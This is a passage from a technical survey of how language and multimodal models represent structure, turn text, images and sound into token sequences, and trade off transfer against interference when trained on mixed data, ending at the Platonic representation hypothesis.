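They could also edit the model's internal representation. Given "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they subtracted the vector for "polite" describing the object and added the one for "polite" describing the subject. The model then continued as if its input had been "The polite economists stopped the tourists". In the representation of −2 + 3 × −4, they changed the 3 to an 8, and the model's answer changed from −14 to −34. Across 31 kinds of edit, the model gave the expected answer 90.3% of the time.

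McCoy and colleagues also tested whether the models store a separate vector for every pair of a word and a role, as Hinton's features would. They left some pairs out when fitting the formula, and in nearly every case it still predicted those pairs far better than it could have if each pair had its own unrelated vector. The exception in GPT-OSS was arithmetic.

### Connectionism or mere implementation?

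If networks have such structured representations, their poor performance on tests like COGS is puzzling. McCoy and colleagues suggest that a network may develop structure only for the combinations in its training data. In an early system that learned a vector for each word, king − man + woman came out close to queen. But if the training text had never mentioned queens, training would not have moved the vector for "queen" to the right place. This explanation is still a conjecture for large models, but it would account for the benefit of varied data, which covers more combinations.

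The findings count against the strongest form of connectionism, which holds that symbols are at best a loose description of what networks do. Llama3-70B learned to use something very much like variables without being programmed to. Yang and colleagues think this partly vindicates Fodor and Pylyshyn, who said that some form of symbol processing is necessary, but not those who said that it has to be innate.

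The edits also answer Fodor and McLaughlin's objection that the parts of a tensor product can't cause anything because they aren't separately present. If subtracting one part and adding another changes the model's answer in the predicted way nine times out of ten, the parts affect what the model does, and that seems to be enough to make them causes.

Their complaint that neural networks are indifferent to systematicity has held up better. In Li and Webb's experiments, the same transformer learned an abstract rule from varied data and a shortcut from restricted data, so the architecture doesn't guarantee systematicity. Varied training explains why a language model is systematic, but it explains human systematicity less well, because children hear far fewer words than a language model is trained on.

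The symbols are inexact, which is a problem for the "mere implementation" reading. Fodor and Pylyshyn meant a system whose rules apply to the form of an expression, whatever it is about, whereas the marks in Llama3-70B carry traces of the particular word. McCoy and colleagues also point out that their edits fail about a tenth of the time, but this is weaker evidence because some failures may come from choosing slightly wrong roles. Another of their experiments provides better evidence. They trained a separate network to reconstruct a sentence from the vector that a language model gives to its final full stop. The network got 71% of complex sentences exactly right from GPT-OSS's own vectors and 96% from vectors computed with the tensor-product formula, although it had never trained on the formula's vectors. The model seems to approximate a structure that the formula captures more cleanly.

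Smolensky proposed something close to this in 1988, that networks approximate symbol systems but never exactly match them. He warned in 1990 that a network which merely implemented a symbolic program would be "just as brittle" as the original. His position best fits the present evidence, at least for the short sentences, sums and programs that researchers have been able to analyse.

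## How current models turn text, images and sound into one sequence

Most of the models in those experiments worked with text alone. A transformer can also take in a photograph or a recording if it is first converted into a sequence of vectors, each the same length as the model's word vectors. Several methods do this, and they differ in how much of the original they preserve.

### A sentence, a photograph and a second of speech

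Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) covers Gemma 4 12B, a model with downloadable weights that accepts text, images and sound. *SenseNova-U1* (2026) describes the design of another open model, from the Chinese company SenseTime, that both interprets and draws pictures. In this table, the photograph row follows SenseTime's method and the other two rows follow Google's.

| Input | Raw data | What one token covers | Tokens |
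|---|---|---|---|
| "A red cup stands on a table" | 27 characters | usually one common word | about 7 |
| Photograph, 1,024 by 1,024 pixels | 3,145,728 numbers | 32 by 32 pixels | 1,024 |
| One second of speech | 16,000 numbers | 40 milliseconds | 25 |

A program called a tokenizer splits the sentence into tokens, which are pieces from a fixed vocabulary. Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which starts with single characters or bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair in a large body of text. Common words end up as single tokens, while rare words stay in pieces. Gemma 4 has a vocabulary of about 262,000 entries. The 12B model looks up each token's vector of 3,840 numbers in a table that takes up about a billion of its 12 billion weights.

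Nothing is lost at this stage, because the tokenizer can turn the tokens back into the exact text. But the vector for "cup" does not list the letters c, u and p, so the model has to learn the spelling indirectly. Earlier chatbots were notorious for miscounting the r's in "strawberry". Gemma's tokenizer splits numbers into single digits, so the model does not have to learn a number's digits indirectly to do arithmetic.

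SenseNova-U1 cuts an image into squares 32 pixels wide. Each square contains 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, which two small convolutional layers turn into a vector of 4,096 numbers, large enough to hold everything in the square. Gemma 4 12B uses squares 48 pixels wide and reduces the 6,912 numbers in each to 3,840. This loses some detail, but the loss may be small because neighbouring pixels are usually very similar.

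Reading the squares row by row separates vertical neighbours. In a photograph 32 squares wide, the square directly below another one comes 32 places later in the sequence. Both models therefore add information about each square's row and column. In SenseNova-U1, every token has three position numbers, for time, height and width, and a word has zeros for height and width.

A model receives sound as a list of air-pressure readings. At 16,000 readings a second, the list can't represent frequencies above 8,000 hertz, which is fine for speech but loses some of the high frequencies in a cymbal's sound. *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model* (2026) explains that Gemma 4 12B cuts the list into chunks of 640 readings, so N readings become ⌈N/640⌉ tokens. The model needs no extra position numbers for the chunks because they are already in time order.

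Inkling, a model from Thinking Machines Lab, discards more of the audio. According to Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines*, it represents sound in 100-millisecond chunks using a mel spectrogram, which records the energy in each frequency band. It then rounds these energies to fixed levels. This process loses the exact shape of the sound wave, but that mostly makes little difference to human listeners.

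### An encoder in front of a language model

Once all three inputs are vectors, the photograph still takes up about 150 times as much of the sequence as the sentence. Engineers put a separate image encoder in front of the language model partly because it can summarize a picture in fewer tokens. Most multimodal models have this design (Harwath, Raj and colleagues, 2026, *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders*). Engineers train the encoder and the language model separately, then connect them with a small network that converts the encoder's vectors into vectors the language model can use.

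The other sizes of Gemma 4 work this way. Their image encoders have 150 or 550 million weights, and Google DeepMind froze them while it trained the language model. Users can limit a picture to as few as 70 tokens or allow up to 1,120.

This design relies on an encoder trained for one purpose having captured whatever the language model will need. If the encoder learned by matching photographs with captions, as CLIP did, a caption such as "a red cup on a table" does little to teach it to record which way the handle points. The language model can't recover what the encoder left out. Encoders also take time and memory. Google's *Gemma 4 12B the developer guide* gives delay and fragmented memory as the reasons for dropping them from the 12B model.

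### Pictures as entries in a codebook

An encoder lets a model take images as input, but the model also needs a way to generate them. Chameleon, which Meta released in 2024, generates images the same way it generates text, by predicting the next token. A separate network compresses a picture of 512 by 512 pixels into 1,024 vectors and replaces each vector with the number of the closest match in a table of 8,192 standard vectors. The transformer treats these numbers as extra words in its vocabulary, and a decoder turns the picture tokens it predicts back into pixels.

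This is the purest version of a common format, because input, output and training objective are the same for text and images. But each image token is one of only 8,192 entries, so it carries just 13 bits. The whole picture is therefore reduced to 1,024 × 13 = 13,312 bits, or about 1.7 kilobytes, compared with 786 kilobytes for the original pixels. The Chameleon paper reports that the model's tokenizer struggled most with pictures that contain a lot of text, where a few pixels can turn one letter into another.

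Speech models lose less detail by rounding in stages. Moshi, a spoken-dialogue model, picks the codebook entry closest to the vector for a short stretch of sound, encodes the remaining error with a second codebook, and so on. An and colleagues explain that Moshi's developers trained the tokens from the first codebook to match features from a speech-understanding network. These tokens therefore carry mostly what the speaker said, while tokens from later codebooks carry more of how it sounded.

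An and colleagues describe two further problems. Words and picture tokens compete for probability within one vocabulary, which can make values inside the network grow until training fails. Chameleon needed an extra normalization step in its attention layers to prevent this. Generating pictures one token at a time is also slow. The model Emu3.5 took minutes per picture until its developers adapted it to predict many picture tokens in parallel. This was about 20 times faster, but Emu3.5 no longer generates pictures the same way it generates text.

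### Words one at a time, pictures all at once

*Transfusion* (2024), also from Meta, uses two training objectives instead of one. The model predicts text token by token but produces a picture by diffusion, which starts with random noise and removes it in steps across the whole picture. Each text token attends only to earlier tokens, while the patches of a picture all attend to one another, because a picture has no natural first patch. In a direct comparison, Transfusion produced better pictures than Chameleon's method with less than a third of the training computation.

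Many newer models use flow matching, a close relative of diffusion. Liu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Tuna-2*, give the equations. Let x₁ be a clean training picture, x₀ random noise and t a number between 0 and 1. The network receives the mixture

xₜ = t x₁ + (1 − t) x₀

together with t and the text prompt, and guesses the clean picture x̂. This guess implies a direction of change, the velocity:

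v = (x̂ − xₜ) / (1 − t)

Training brings v closer to its true value, x₁ − x₀.

If a pixel has a clean brightness of 0.8 and noise of −0.4, the mixture at t = 0.25 is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × (−0.4) = −0.1. If the network correctly predicts the clean brightness, v = (0.8 + 0.1) / 0.75 = 1.2. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and repeatedly takes a small step in the direction of v. A step from t = 0.25 to t = 0.5 changes the pixel from −0.1 to −0.1 + 0.25 × 1.2 = 0.2. Brightness can change gradually like this, but a choice between words such as "cup" and "plate" has no intermediate values.

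Some models go further and use different weights for interpreting and generating images. BAGEL, a 2025 model from ByteDance, has separate image encoders and sets of weights for the two tasks, and only the attention operation spans the whole sequence, according to *G²TR* (2026). BAGEL uses only 7 billion of its 14 billion weights at a time. An and colleagues say the tasks are split because answering a question about a picture requires a compact summary, while generating one requires every detail.

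BAGEL also had to learn some skills separately for text and images. *Emerging Properties in Unified Multimodal Pretraining* (2025) reports that it could spell "hello" correctly inside a picture only after training on somewhere between 1.5 and 4.5 trillion tokens. A language model can easily write "hello" as text, but this ability evidently helps little with drawing the letters.

### Raw pixels and raw sound

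SenseNova-U1 and Tuna-2 use no pretrained image encoder. They take in raw image patches and generate images directly as pixels. *PixelUMM* (2026) extends the idea to video, where a patch also covers a short stretch of time.

Liu and colleagues created Tuna-2 by removing parts from an earlier model, Tuna. Tuna had both an image encoder and an autoencoder, a network that compresses pictures into a smaller grid of numbers and expands them again. Tuna-R keeps only the image encoder, and Tuna-2 has neither.

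| Test | Tuna | Tuna-R | Tuna-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading text in images (OCRBench) | 74.3 | 78.3 | 79.7 |
| Counting objects (CountBench) | 73.5 | 77.8 | 81.7 |
| Finding small details (V*) | 52.4 | 57.6 | 59.2 |
| College-level questions (MMMU) | 49.8 | 51.1 | 50.7 |
| Drawing what the prompt asks for (GenEval) | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Editing images (ImgEdit) | 4.31 | 4.18 | 4.09 |

Tuna-2 was generally the best of the three models at understanding images and the worst at generating them, though most of the gaps between it and Tuna-R were small. Tuna-R scored higher on the perception tests early in training, but Tuna-2 later overtook it. Liu and colleagues conclude that models do not need pretrained encoders.

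Seven months later another team, also mostly at Meta, found that an encoder does help. In *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*, Brown, Hoang and colleagues (2026) trained every model from scratch on the same data with the same total computation. With a language model of 1.7 billion weights, the version with an encoder scored 44.4% on questions about images, compared with 39.0% for the version without one, and 38.2% on questions about text and charts in images, compared with 25.2%. Enlarging the language model by 0.4 billion weights, the size of the encoder, instead of using an encoder did not help. Across five model sizes, the encoder-free version needed about three times as much computation to match the version with an encoder.

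Brown and colleagues then tested which feature of the encoder made the difference. An encoder trained from scratch along with the language model did just as well as a pretrained one, so pretraining was not the reason. The encoder also did not need to sit in front of the language model. Putting image-only weights inside the first eight of the language model's 28 layers gave a score of 45.0%, compared with 35.1% for the last eight. The benefit therefore comes from reserving some weights for images early in the processing.

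This may explain part of Tuna-2's success. Tuna-R combined a pretrained encoder with a language model that had already learned from text. In a similar setup, Brown and colleagues found that a pretrained encoder did worse than a new one, so Tuna-R may have been a fairly weak baseline. But Brown and colleagues' encoder-free model also did worse than the new encoder in that setup, and they did not train any of their models to generate images, so the two studies remain hard to compare. Brown and colleagues provide the better test of encoders because they changed one feature at a time. They also note that Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling without an encoder but gave its successor, Inkling 2 Small, an image encoder with 292 million weights.

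Encoder-free models can mix text, images and sound from the first layer, but they seem to learn to process each separately at first, as encoders would. Harwath and colleagues gave Gemma 4 12B the same recordings with different text and pictures. In the first 12 of its 48 layers, the vectors for the sound hardly changed when the text and pictures did. The researchers then processed the words, picture and sound of each question separately up to a given layer before combining them. Accuracy stayed near the usual 40% when they combined them by layer 12, and fell to the 25% expected from guessing when they waited much longer.

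The first three layers had learned to turn raw sound into something very close to the frequency measurements that engineers once calculated for speech recognizers. Harwath and colleagues copied most of the sound processing in the first 12 layers, which have 2.73 billion weights, into a network about 7% of that size, so a dedicated encoder would have been much smaller. In a benchmark they cite, Gemma 4 12B got 23.9% of words wrong when transcribing speech, while two smaller Gemma 4 models with sound encoders got 11.8% and 11.1% wrong.

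### Text as pictures

A model that takes in pictures as raw patches can take in pictures of text the same way. In October 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-OCR, which reads a page from an image and writes it out as text. The model reproduced about 97% of the text correctly when it used up to ten times fewer image tokens than the page has text tokens, but only about 60% when it used 20 times fewer. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, wondered publicly whether all input to language models should be images, since that would do away with tokenizers and preserve bold type and layout.

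A picture of text can be more compact than the text itself because a text token can only be one of a few hundred thousand entries, while an image token is a vector of many numbers that can take almost any value, so it can hold several words. But a network can also pack several words into one vector without drawing them. In December 2025, Ivan Lee and two colleagues found that averaging the vectors of neighbouring words let a model reconstruct the text at least as well as DeepSeek's image encoder did, and worked better for predicting what came next. The compactness therefore seems to come from continuous vectors rather than from pictures.

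Glyph, published by Tsinghua University and Zhipu in the same month as DeepSeek-OCR, feeds long documents to a model as images, which reduces their length in tokens by a factor of three to four. The paper reports that the model had trouble with long strings of random letters and digits. The surrounding letters help a reader guess a blurred letter in "table", but not one in a serial number. In DeepSeek-OCR 2, from January 2026, the encoder rearranges the image tokens into a sensible reading order, which improved accuracy on complicated pages. All three models still write their answers as ordinary text tokens.

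### Everything as bytes

Any digital file is a sequence of bytes, so a model that reads bytes would need no tokenizer, patches or spectrograms. However, its input sequences would be much longer. The sentence about the red cup would grow from 7 tokens to 27 bytes, which is manageable, but the uncompressed photograph would grow from 1,024 tokens to more than three million bytes. Full attention over the photograph's bytes would take about ten trillion comparisons in every layer, instead of one million.

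Byte-level models therefore group the bytes again inside the network. Meta's Byte Latent Transformer, a text-only model from December 2024, starts a new group wherever the next byte is hard to predict. Easy stretches, such as the end of a long word, then take little computation. At 8 billion weights, it matched a model with an ordinary tokenizer and could produce text with as little as half the computation. It also handled misspellings better.

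In 2023, researchers at Apple trained a network called ByteFormer on the bytes of other kinds of file. It recognized 77% of ImageNet photographs correctly from uncompressed TIFF files and, when trained separately, recognized spoken commands from sound files. It did worse on JPEG files, because after compression a byte no longer corresponds to a particular spot in the picture. Two files of the same photograph can have almost no bytes in common, so representing everything as bytes may hide the similarities that a network needs to learn from.

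### What the leading models disclose

Several of the newest open models use a common format only for input. Gemma 4 12B accepts text, images and sound but produces only text. Inkling does the same, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026). An and colleagues list 43 models from 2023 to May 2026, and none produces all four of text, images, sound and video.

Much less is public about the strongest commercial models. An and colleagues list only models with a documented architecture, and their list includes no GPT, Claude or Gemini model. Older documents give some idea of how these families began. Google's first Gemini report, in 2023, described a model that took in text, images, sound and video and could generate images as discrete tokens, as Chameleon does. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that one network handled all of GPT-4o's inputs and outputs, and in 2025 that GPT-4o generated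 images autoregressively (piece by piece) rather than by diffusion. Claude 3, from 2024, accepted text and images and produced only text.

Neither these documents nor experience with the models reveals how Gemini 4, GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 works. When a chatbot returns a picture, the network that wrote the reply may also have generated the picture, or it may have sent a prompt to a separate image generator.

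In models with a public design, words, image patches and chunks of sound share one format in the middle of the network, where they are vectors of equal length in one sequence. The output formats generally still differ. Even the simple SenseNova-U1 selects words from a vocabulary but generates pixels by flow matching, and its smaller version has 8.2 billion weights for understanding and another 8.2 billion for drawing. Fully discrete models like Chameleon come closest to a common format for both input and output, but they lose detail and draw slowly.

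## Does training on several data types together help or hurt?

Once words, image patches and sound are in one sequence, the same weights can process all of them. The common parameters claim is that they can do so well. Training on one data type may improve a model's work with another, which researchers call transfer. The data types may also compete for a limited number of weights, which is called interference. Both can happen in one network at the same time, so researchers measure the net effect by training comparable models with and without the extra data.

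A model trained on 50 billion tokens of text and 50 billion of pictures may be worse at text than a model trained on 100 billion tokens of text, simply because it had half as much text. A fairer comparison gives both models the same amount of text and adds the pictures to one, though that model then takes more compute to train.

### One language model, three ways of sharing weights

Wu, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Understanding-Generation Synergy in Native Unified Multimodal Models*, carefully tested this on images. They started every model from Qwen3-1.7B, a language model with 1.7 billion weights trained only on text. The models worked directly with pixels, so no pretrained image encoder could affect the result. *SenseNova-U1*, which supplied most of the data, also works this way. They trained one version to understand images, one to generate and edit them, and one to do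 both. The joint version was trained on as many examples of each kind as the single-task versions, about 78 million for understanding and 185 million for generation.

They did this with two designs. The first passes every token through the same weights. The second keeps text in the language model and sends all image tokens through a parallel branch of new weights, though attention still spans the whole sequence. After seeing the results, they added a third design that splits the work by task. The language model handles text and input images, and the new branch handles only the image being generated.

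| Test | All shared, one task | All shared, both | Image branch, one task | Image branch, both | Split by task, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General questions about images | 67.82 | 68.70 | 64.20 | 61.58 | 69.02 |
| Reading text and charts | 71.96 | 72.12 | 66.84 | 62.11 | 72.09 |
| Vision-centred questions | 60.72 | 61.77 | 59.54 | 57.49 | 62.38 |
| Drawing what the prompt asks for (GenEval2) | 51.16 | 51.03 | 57.55 | 63.47 | 63.96 |
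| Following long prompts (DPG) | 79.11 | 78.12 | 82.06 | 83.09 | 82.31 |
| Predicted human preference (HPSv3) | 7.05 | 5.92 | 7.72 | 7.97 | 7.90 |

When everything was shared, joint training made the model slightly better at understanding images and worse at generating them. The harm was mostly to how attractive the pictures were, since scores on GenEval2, which checks things like objects, colours and positions, hardly changed. With a separate image branch, joint training improved image generation but hurt understanding.

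Wu and colleagues suggest that when understanding and generation share weights, one task comes to dominate them. Understanding dominates in the language model because it already contains concepts that help to answer questions, while generation dominates in the new branch, which starts without those concepts. This is a hypothesis, but the mix of training examples was the same in both designs, so the mix alone can't explain the reversal.

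The weaker task still had some benefit. Wu and colleagues froze the fully shared models, trained simple classifiers on their internal vectors, and found that the joint model's vectors held more information about which objects a photograph shows, where they are and how far away. In the design with an image branch, learning to understand images brought the vectors for generated pictures closer to those for their captions.

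Splitting by task avoided both losses. However, Wu and colleagues did not train single-task versions of this design, so the results show that the two skills can coexist, but not that they improve each other. This model also had more weights than the fully shared one and got extra training in reconstructing pictures from partly hidden copies.

Other studies mostly find that understanding helps generation more than the reverse. *LongCat-Next* (2026) compared a model trained on 50 billion tokens of each task with models trained on 100 billion tokens of one. After a correction for the halved data, the joint model's error was within 0.006 of the specialist's for understanding and 0.02 lower for generation. *UMM-JEPA* (2026) reaches the same conclusion from several controlled studies, and adds that how much generation helps understanding depends on the task. *UniG2U-Bench* (2026) found that finished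 unified models often understand images less well than the understanding-only models their developers started from. It attributes this to interference, but the comparison is weaker evidence because the developers also changed the training data.

### Tasks that need the same knowledge

Wu and colleagues then used the task-split design to look for cases where the two tasks should help each other. They trained a model to solve geometry problems, with or without practice in drawing and editing geometric diagrams. They also converted the drawing examples into written descriptions to check whether the model benefited simply from seeing more diagrams.

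| Training | Geometry3K | PGPS9K | MathVerse | MathVista |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solving problems only | 59.90 | 72.40 | 60.13 | 71.80 |
| Plus describing diagrams | 63.56 | 73.90 | 59.11 | 73.60 |
| Plus drawing diagrams | 65.39 | 73.40 | 63.15 | 74.30 |

Drawing helped on all four tests and beat describing on three. But describing alone gave two thirds of the gain on Geometry3K, so the additional data accounted for much of that improvement.

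The second case used SVG, a file format that stores a picture as code for shapes and lines. One task was to write the code for an icon, and the other was to draw the icon from its code. A model trained in both directions scored 86.52 at drawing, compared with 80.21 for a model trained only to draw. Its score for writing code rose from 80.64 to 81.70. Both directions used the same 359,000 pairs, so the gains did not come from new icons.

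In the third case, the model answered questions about three-dimensional space and predicted how a scene would look from another viewpoint. Joint training raised its average score on nine tests of spatial understanding from 57.15 to 59.01 and improved its predicted views.

Transfer can also be narrow. In *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining*, Han, Tong and colleagues (2026) trained models to draw computer-generated scenes of simple objects and answer questions about them, but left one concept out of one of the tasks. A model that encountered yellow in only one task could not handle it in the other, whichever task that was. Size, number and spatial relations carried over to some extent from answering questions to drawing, but hardly at all in the other direction, apart from a little for number.

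When Han and colleagues later trained the models on the missing concept, those that had drawn a colour learned to recognize it faster than models that had never encountered it. Models that had recognized a colour did not learn to draw it any faster. Using one network for both tasks evidently does not guarantee that it has a single concept of yellow.

### One model or two in a row

An engineer could avoid interference altogether by connecting two specialized models. Wu and colleagues compared such a pipeline with a single model on image edits that take some reasoning, such as showing what a cup would look like after a fall. In the pipeline, one model used the picture to write an explicit instruction ("break the cup into pieces"), and the other carried it out. The single model did both. All three models started from the same weights and were trained on the same examples.

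The single model scored 18.88% on RISEBench, compared with 16.66% for the pipeline, and 68.33 on KRIS-Bench, compared with 66.48. The RISEBench difference is only eight successful edits out of 360, and the pipeline did better on the logical puzzles. Writing the instruction out seems useful with either a single model or a pipeline. *Does Understanding Inform Generation in Unified Multimodal Models?* (2025) found that unified models often fail to apply their understanding when generating images, and that explicit reasoning in words narrows the gap.

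### What pictures do to language

Developers have worried more about losing language ability than picture quality. *Acquiring Linguistic Knowledge from Multimodal Input* (2024) pointed out that image tasks might use up weights a model needs for language, and that few teams tested their multimodal models on language alone.

Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Language Modeling*, tested how visual data affects language modeling by training models from scratch on 520 billion tokens of text, with or without another 520 billion of visual data. They measured perplexity, or how uncertain a model is about the next token. Lower is better, and a perplexity of 15 is like choosing among 15 equally likely tokens. Adding video without any text slightly improved perplexity on ordinary web text. Adding images with captions made it slightly worse, and captions that differed more from web text generally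 did more harm. Tong and colleagues attribute most of the harm to the captions rather than the pictures. On text less like the training data, however, every mixture did a little worse than text alone.

Han and colleagues found something similar with models of the same size, which used 1.5 billion weights per token. Learning to caption pictures slightly weakened the models' language performance, while learning to draw them had no clear effect. In another experiment, they trained models on 50 billion tokens of text and 50 billion tokens of pictures, mostly without captions. Natural photographs raised perplexity by 0.075, and plain coloured backgrounds lowered it by 0.211. Both changes are small, since perplexity in their larger runs was around 16. A model can learn almost nothing about English from a plain background, so the benefit probably comes from a general effect on training.

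Adding text to the training data improves a model's abilities with images much more than adding images improves its abilities with text. Han and colleagues kept the visual data at 50 billion tokens and added up to 200 billion tokens of text. As the text increased, the models got steadily better at every type of question about images, and they also generated better images. Tong and colleagues trained one model on 100 billion tokens of questions about images, and others on 20 billion tokens of these questions plus 80 billion tokens of text, unlabelled video or captioned images. All the models trained on a mixture performed better than the one trained only on questions.

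Training a model on language before introducing images does not seem to protect its language ability. Han and colleagues trained models with 13.5 billion weights on 2 trillion tokens. They gave one model images from the start and another the same number of images, but only in the last 40% of training. The model given images from the start scored higher on language tests (52.86% versus 51.78%) and on image understanding (41.42 versus 40.66).

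### Scaling laws for mixed data

A scaling law predicts a model's loss, or prediction error, from its size and the amount of data it is trained on. Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models*, extended these laws to mixtures of data types by adding a term for how much the types help or compete with each other. They ran over 250 experiments on seven data types, with models of 8 million to 30 billion weights. Their 30-billion-weight model of speech and text clearly outperformed models trained on either alone. In 2025 Mustafa Shukor and colleagues trained 457 models on images and text. Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws*, report that early fusion, in which one network processes both types together from the start, did better than other designs in small models, but that the designs performed similarly at large scale.

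Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures*, provide the most detailed estimates for sound. They ran 268 experiments on text, images and sound, with models of 457 million to 8.3 billion weights and up to 150 billion tokens. They begin with the standard law for a single data type:

L = E + A / Nᵅ + B / Dᵝ

N is the number of weights, D is the number of tokens, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. The other letters are constants estimated from the experiments. For mixtures, Khandelwal and colleagues replace N and D with effective amounts. If h is the share of the data that belongs to the type in question, and hₖ is the share of another type k, then

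N_eff = N exp(c(1 − h))

D_eff = D exp(Σₖ vₖ hₖ)

A negative c means that other data types use up capacity, and a negative vₖ means that type k makes the data less useful. They estimated these values of v:

| Effect of | On text | On images | On sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | – | −0.583 | −0.102 |
| Images | −0.558 | – | −0.795 |
| Sound | 0.146 | 0.130 | – |

If images make up 10% of the tokens and text the rest, the text counts as only exp(−0.558 × 0.1) ≈ 0.95 of its actual amount. Because c is −0.46 for text, the model also predicts text as if it had about 4.5% fewer weights. With equal amounts of text and images, the effective amount of text falls by 24% and the effective number of weights by 21%.

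The effects of sound on the other two types are too uncertain to distinguish from zero, so adding sound seems to reduce data efficiency very little for text and images. Joint training hurts sound badly, however. Its c is −1.87, so when sound makes up a tenth of the data, the model processes it as if the model had only 19% of its weights. Repeating scarce recordings or pictures doesn't help for long, because a third pass over the same data is worth 43% of a pass over new data for sound and 23% for images.

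The law predicted eight of nine losses to within 2.6% in three new training runs, including one with a larger model. But the single figure for text's effect on images combines image understanding and image generation. When Khandelwal and colleagues separated the two, text helped understanding (+0.400) and hurt generation (−0.716).

Tong and colleagues and Han and colleagues found that text helps generation too. One likely reason for the disagreement is that their models had separate weights for text and images, whereas in Khandelwal and colleagues' models all the data types ended up using the same ones. The studies also disagree about how much data images need. Tong and colleagues estimate that a model with 100 billion weights would need 14 times as much image data per token of text as a model with 1 billion. Khandelwal and colleagues found that images and text need the same balance between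 weights and data. They warn against treating their constants as universal, because these depend on the tokenizers and the training objective.

### Data without partners

Most pictures have no caption and most recordings have no transcript. Ma and Narayanan asked what such unpaired data can teach. In one of their tasks, a small network received a row of four handwritten digits and a recording of four spoken ones, and had to give four answers:

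- the first digit in the picture
- the second digit in the recording
- the third digit, which was the same in both
- the last digit of the sum of the two fourth digits

If the picture ends in 7 and the recording in 5, the final answer is 2. Neither source gives any clue to it alone.

Extra unpaired pictures and recordings improved the first three answers but never the sum, which the network could learn only from pairs. It stayed at chance on the sum until it had at least about 2,900 different pairs and had seen pairs about 40,000 times, counting repeats.

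Pairs also made unpaired data more useful. In a task with questions about photographs, adding 124,000 questions without photographs reduced the loss by 0.92 when the network had 128 pairs and by 1.20 when it had about 4,000. These were small classification tasks, and Ma and Narayanan did not test language-model training. Their result is compatible with Tong and colleagues' finding about unlabelled video, since Tong and colleagues' models were also trained on pictures paired with questions.

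### Which weights to share

Engineers increasingly share some weights across data types and separate others. Weixin Liang and colleagues introduced the Mixture-of-Transformers in 2024. It gives each data type its own copy of nearly all the weights, but attention spans the whole sequence. With 7 billion active weights and pictures encoded as in Chameleon, it used 55.8% of the computation of a fully shared model to match that model's performance. Wu and colleagues built their separate branches on the same principle.

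Han and colleagues looked for the parts of a transformer that cause joint training to hurt performance. They gave text and images separate copies of different parts and compared each joint model with models trained on one data type. Negative numbers mean joint training helped.

| Parts with separate copies | Change in text perplexity | Change in image loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | +0.272 | +0.0537 |
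| The small networks that process each vector | −0.211 | −0.0168 |
| Those networks and attention | −0.045 | −0.0064 |
| Everything tested | about 0 | about 0 |

Sharing everything hurt both data types, while separating everything removed the harm but also the benefit. The best arrangement shared attention, which lets the data types exchange information, but gave each data type its own small networks. Han and colleagues chose very simple companion data, plain backgrounds and repeated letters, to make the differences easy to see. With natural photographs, the same arrangement still made perplexity slightly worse, so it doesn't eliminate interference. The separate copies increased the total number of weights from 1.5 to 2.3 billion, although each token still used only 1.5 billion.

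A model can also learn how to divide its weights. Tong and colleagues replaced the fixed copies with a mixture of 256 experts, from which the model chose 16 for each token. With the same amount of computation, this beat both the fixed copies and the Mixture-of-Transformers. Most experts specialized in text, but the later layers had more experts that specialized in images or handled both. The model used nearly the same experts for understanding images as for generating them, which seems to contradict Wu and colleagues' case for separating the two tasks. The results may differ because Tong and colleagues used vectors from a pretrained encoder for both tasks, while Wu and colleagues used raw pixels.

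These results give pluralists some support. Minsky argued that different purposes need different representations, and Wu and colleagues' most successful design divides images by purpose. Brown and colleagues found that image-only weights help in the early layers, which also favours specialized parts.

Connectionists can answer that the specialized parts all learned by the same method, and that the division of labour in Tong and colleagues' model was itself learned. In 1986, Hinton and colleagues already expected a connectionist system to contain separate modules. The parts also do the same arithmetic on the same kind of vectors, using different weights. Sloman's maps and formulas differ more deeply, because each has its own rules for drawing conclusions. Separate weights are therefore not a second formalism, though they are a problem for anyone who wants every weight to serve every data type.

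## Do networks trained on different data types arrive at the same representation?

Sharing weights does not guarantee common content, as the models that encountered yellow in only one task showed. Some researchers think that common content can also arise without shared weights. In 2024 four researchers at MIT proposed that, as they improve, a network trained only on text and a network trained only on pictures come to represent the world in the same way.

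### One world behind the data

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) expect better networks to converge on one statistical model of reality, whatever data they learn from, because a network has to model the world that produced its data to predict that data well. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only shadows on the wall of a cave. A photograph of a red cup and a sentence about it are like two shadows of the same cup.

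Separately trained networks will not produce identical vectors, because the vectors may differ in length and the order of their entries is arbitrary. Huh and colleagues therefore compare the similarities between items. If f(a) is a network's vector for item a, the similarity of items a and b is f(a) · f(b). In this sense, two networks represent the world in the same way if they give the same result for every comparison, such as whether a cup is closer to a mug than to a dog.

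They give three reasons to expect convergence. Few representations work well for many tasks at once, larger networks are more likely to find the best one, and training tends to favour simple solutions. They also prove it for an idealized world. Suppose that a network learns to distinguish observations that occur close together from pairs picked at random. Its best solution is

f(a) · f(b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))] + c

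where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur together and c is a constant. If every event produces exactly one picture and one sentence, and no two events produce the same ones, these probabilities are the same for pictures as for sentences. The similarities must then match too, up to a constant.

Real data doesn't meet this condition, because thousands of photographs fit the sentence "a red cup stands on a table". Huh and colleagues acknowledge that words may not convey what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, and that a picture can hardly convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". They suggest that the information that images and text share limits how far their representations can converge. In one test on real data, they derived one arrangement of colours from how often colours occur near each other in photographs, and another from a language model's vectors for colour words.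 Both roughly matched the arrangement of colours in human perception.

### Counting shared neighbours

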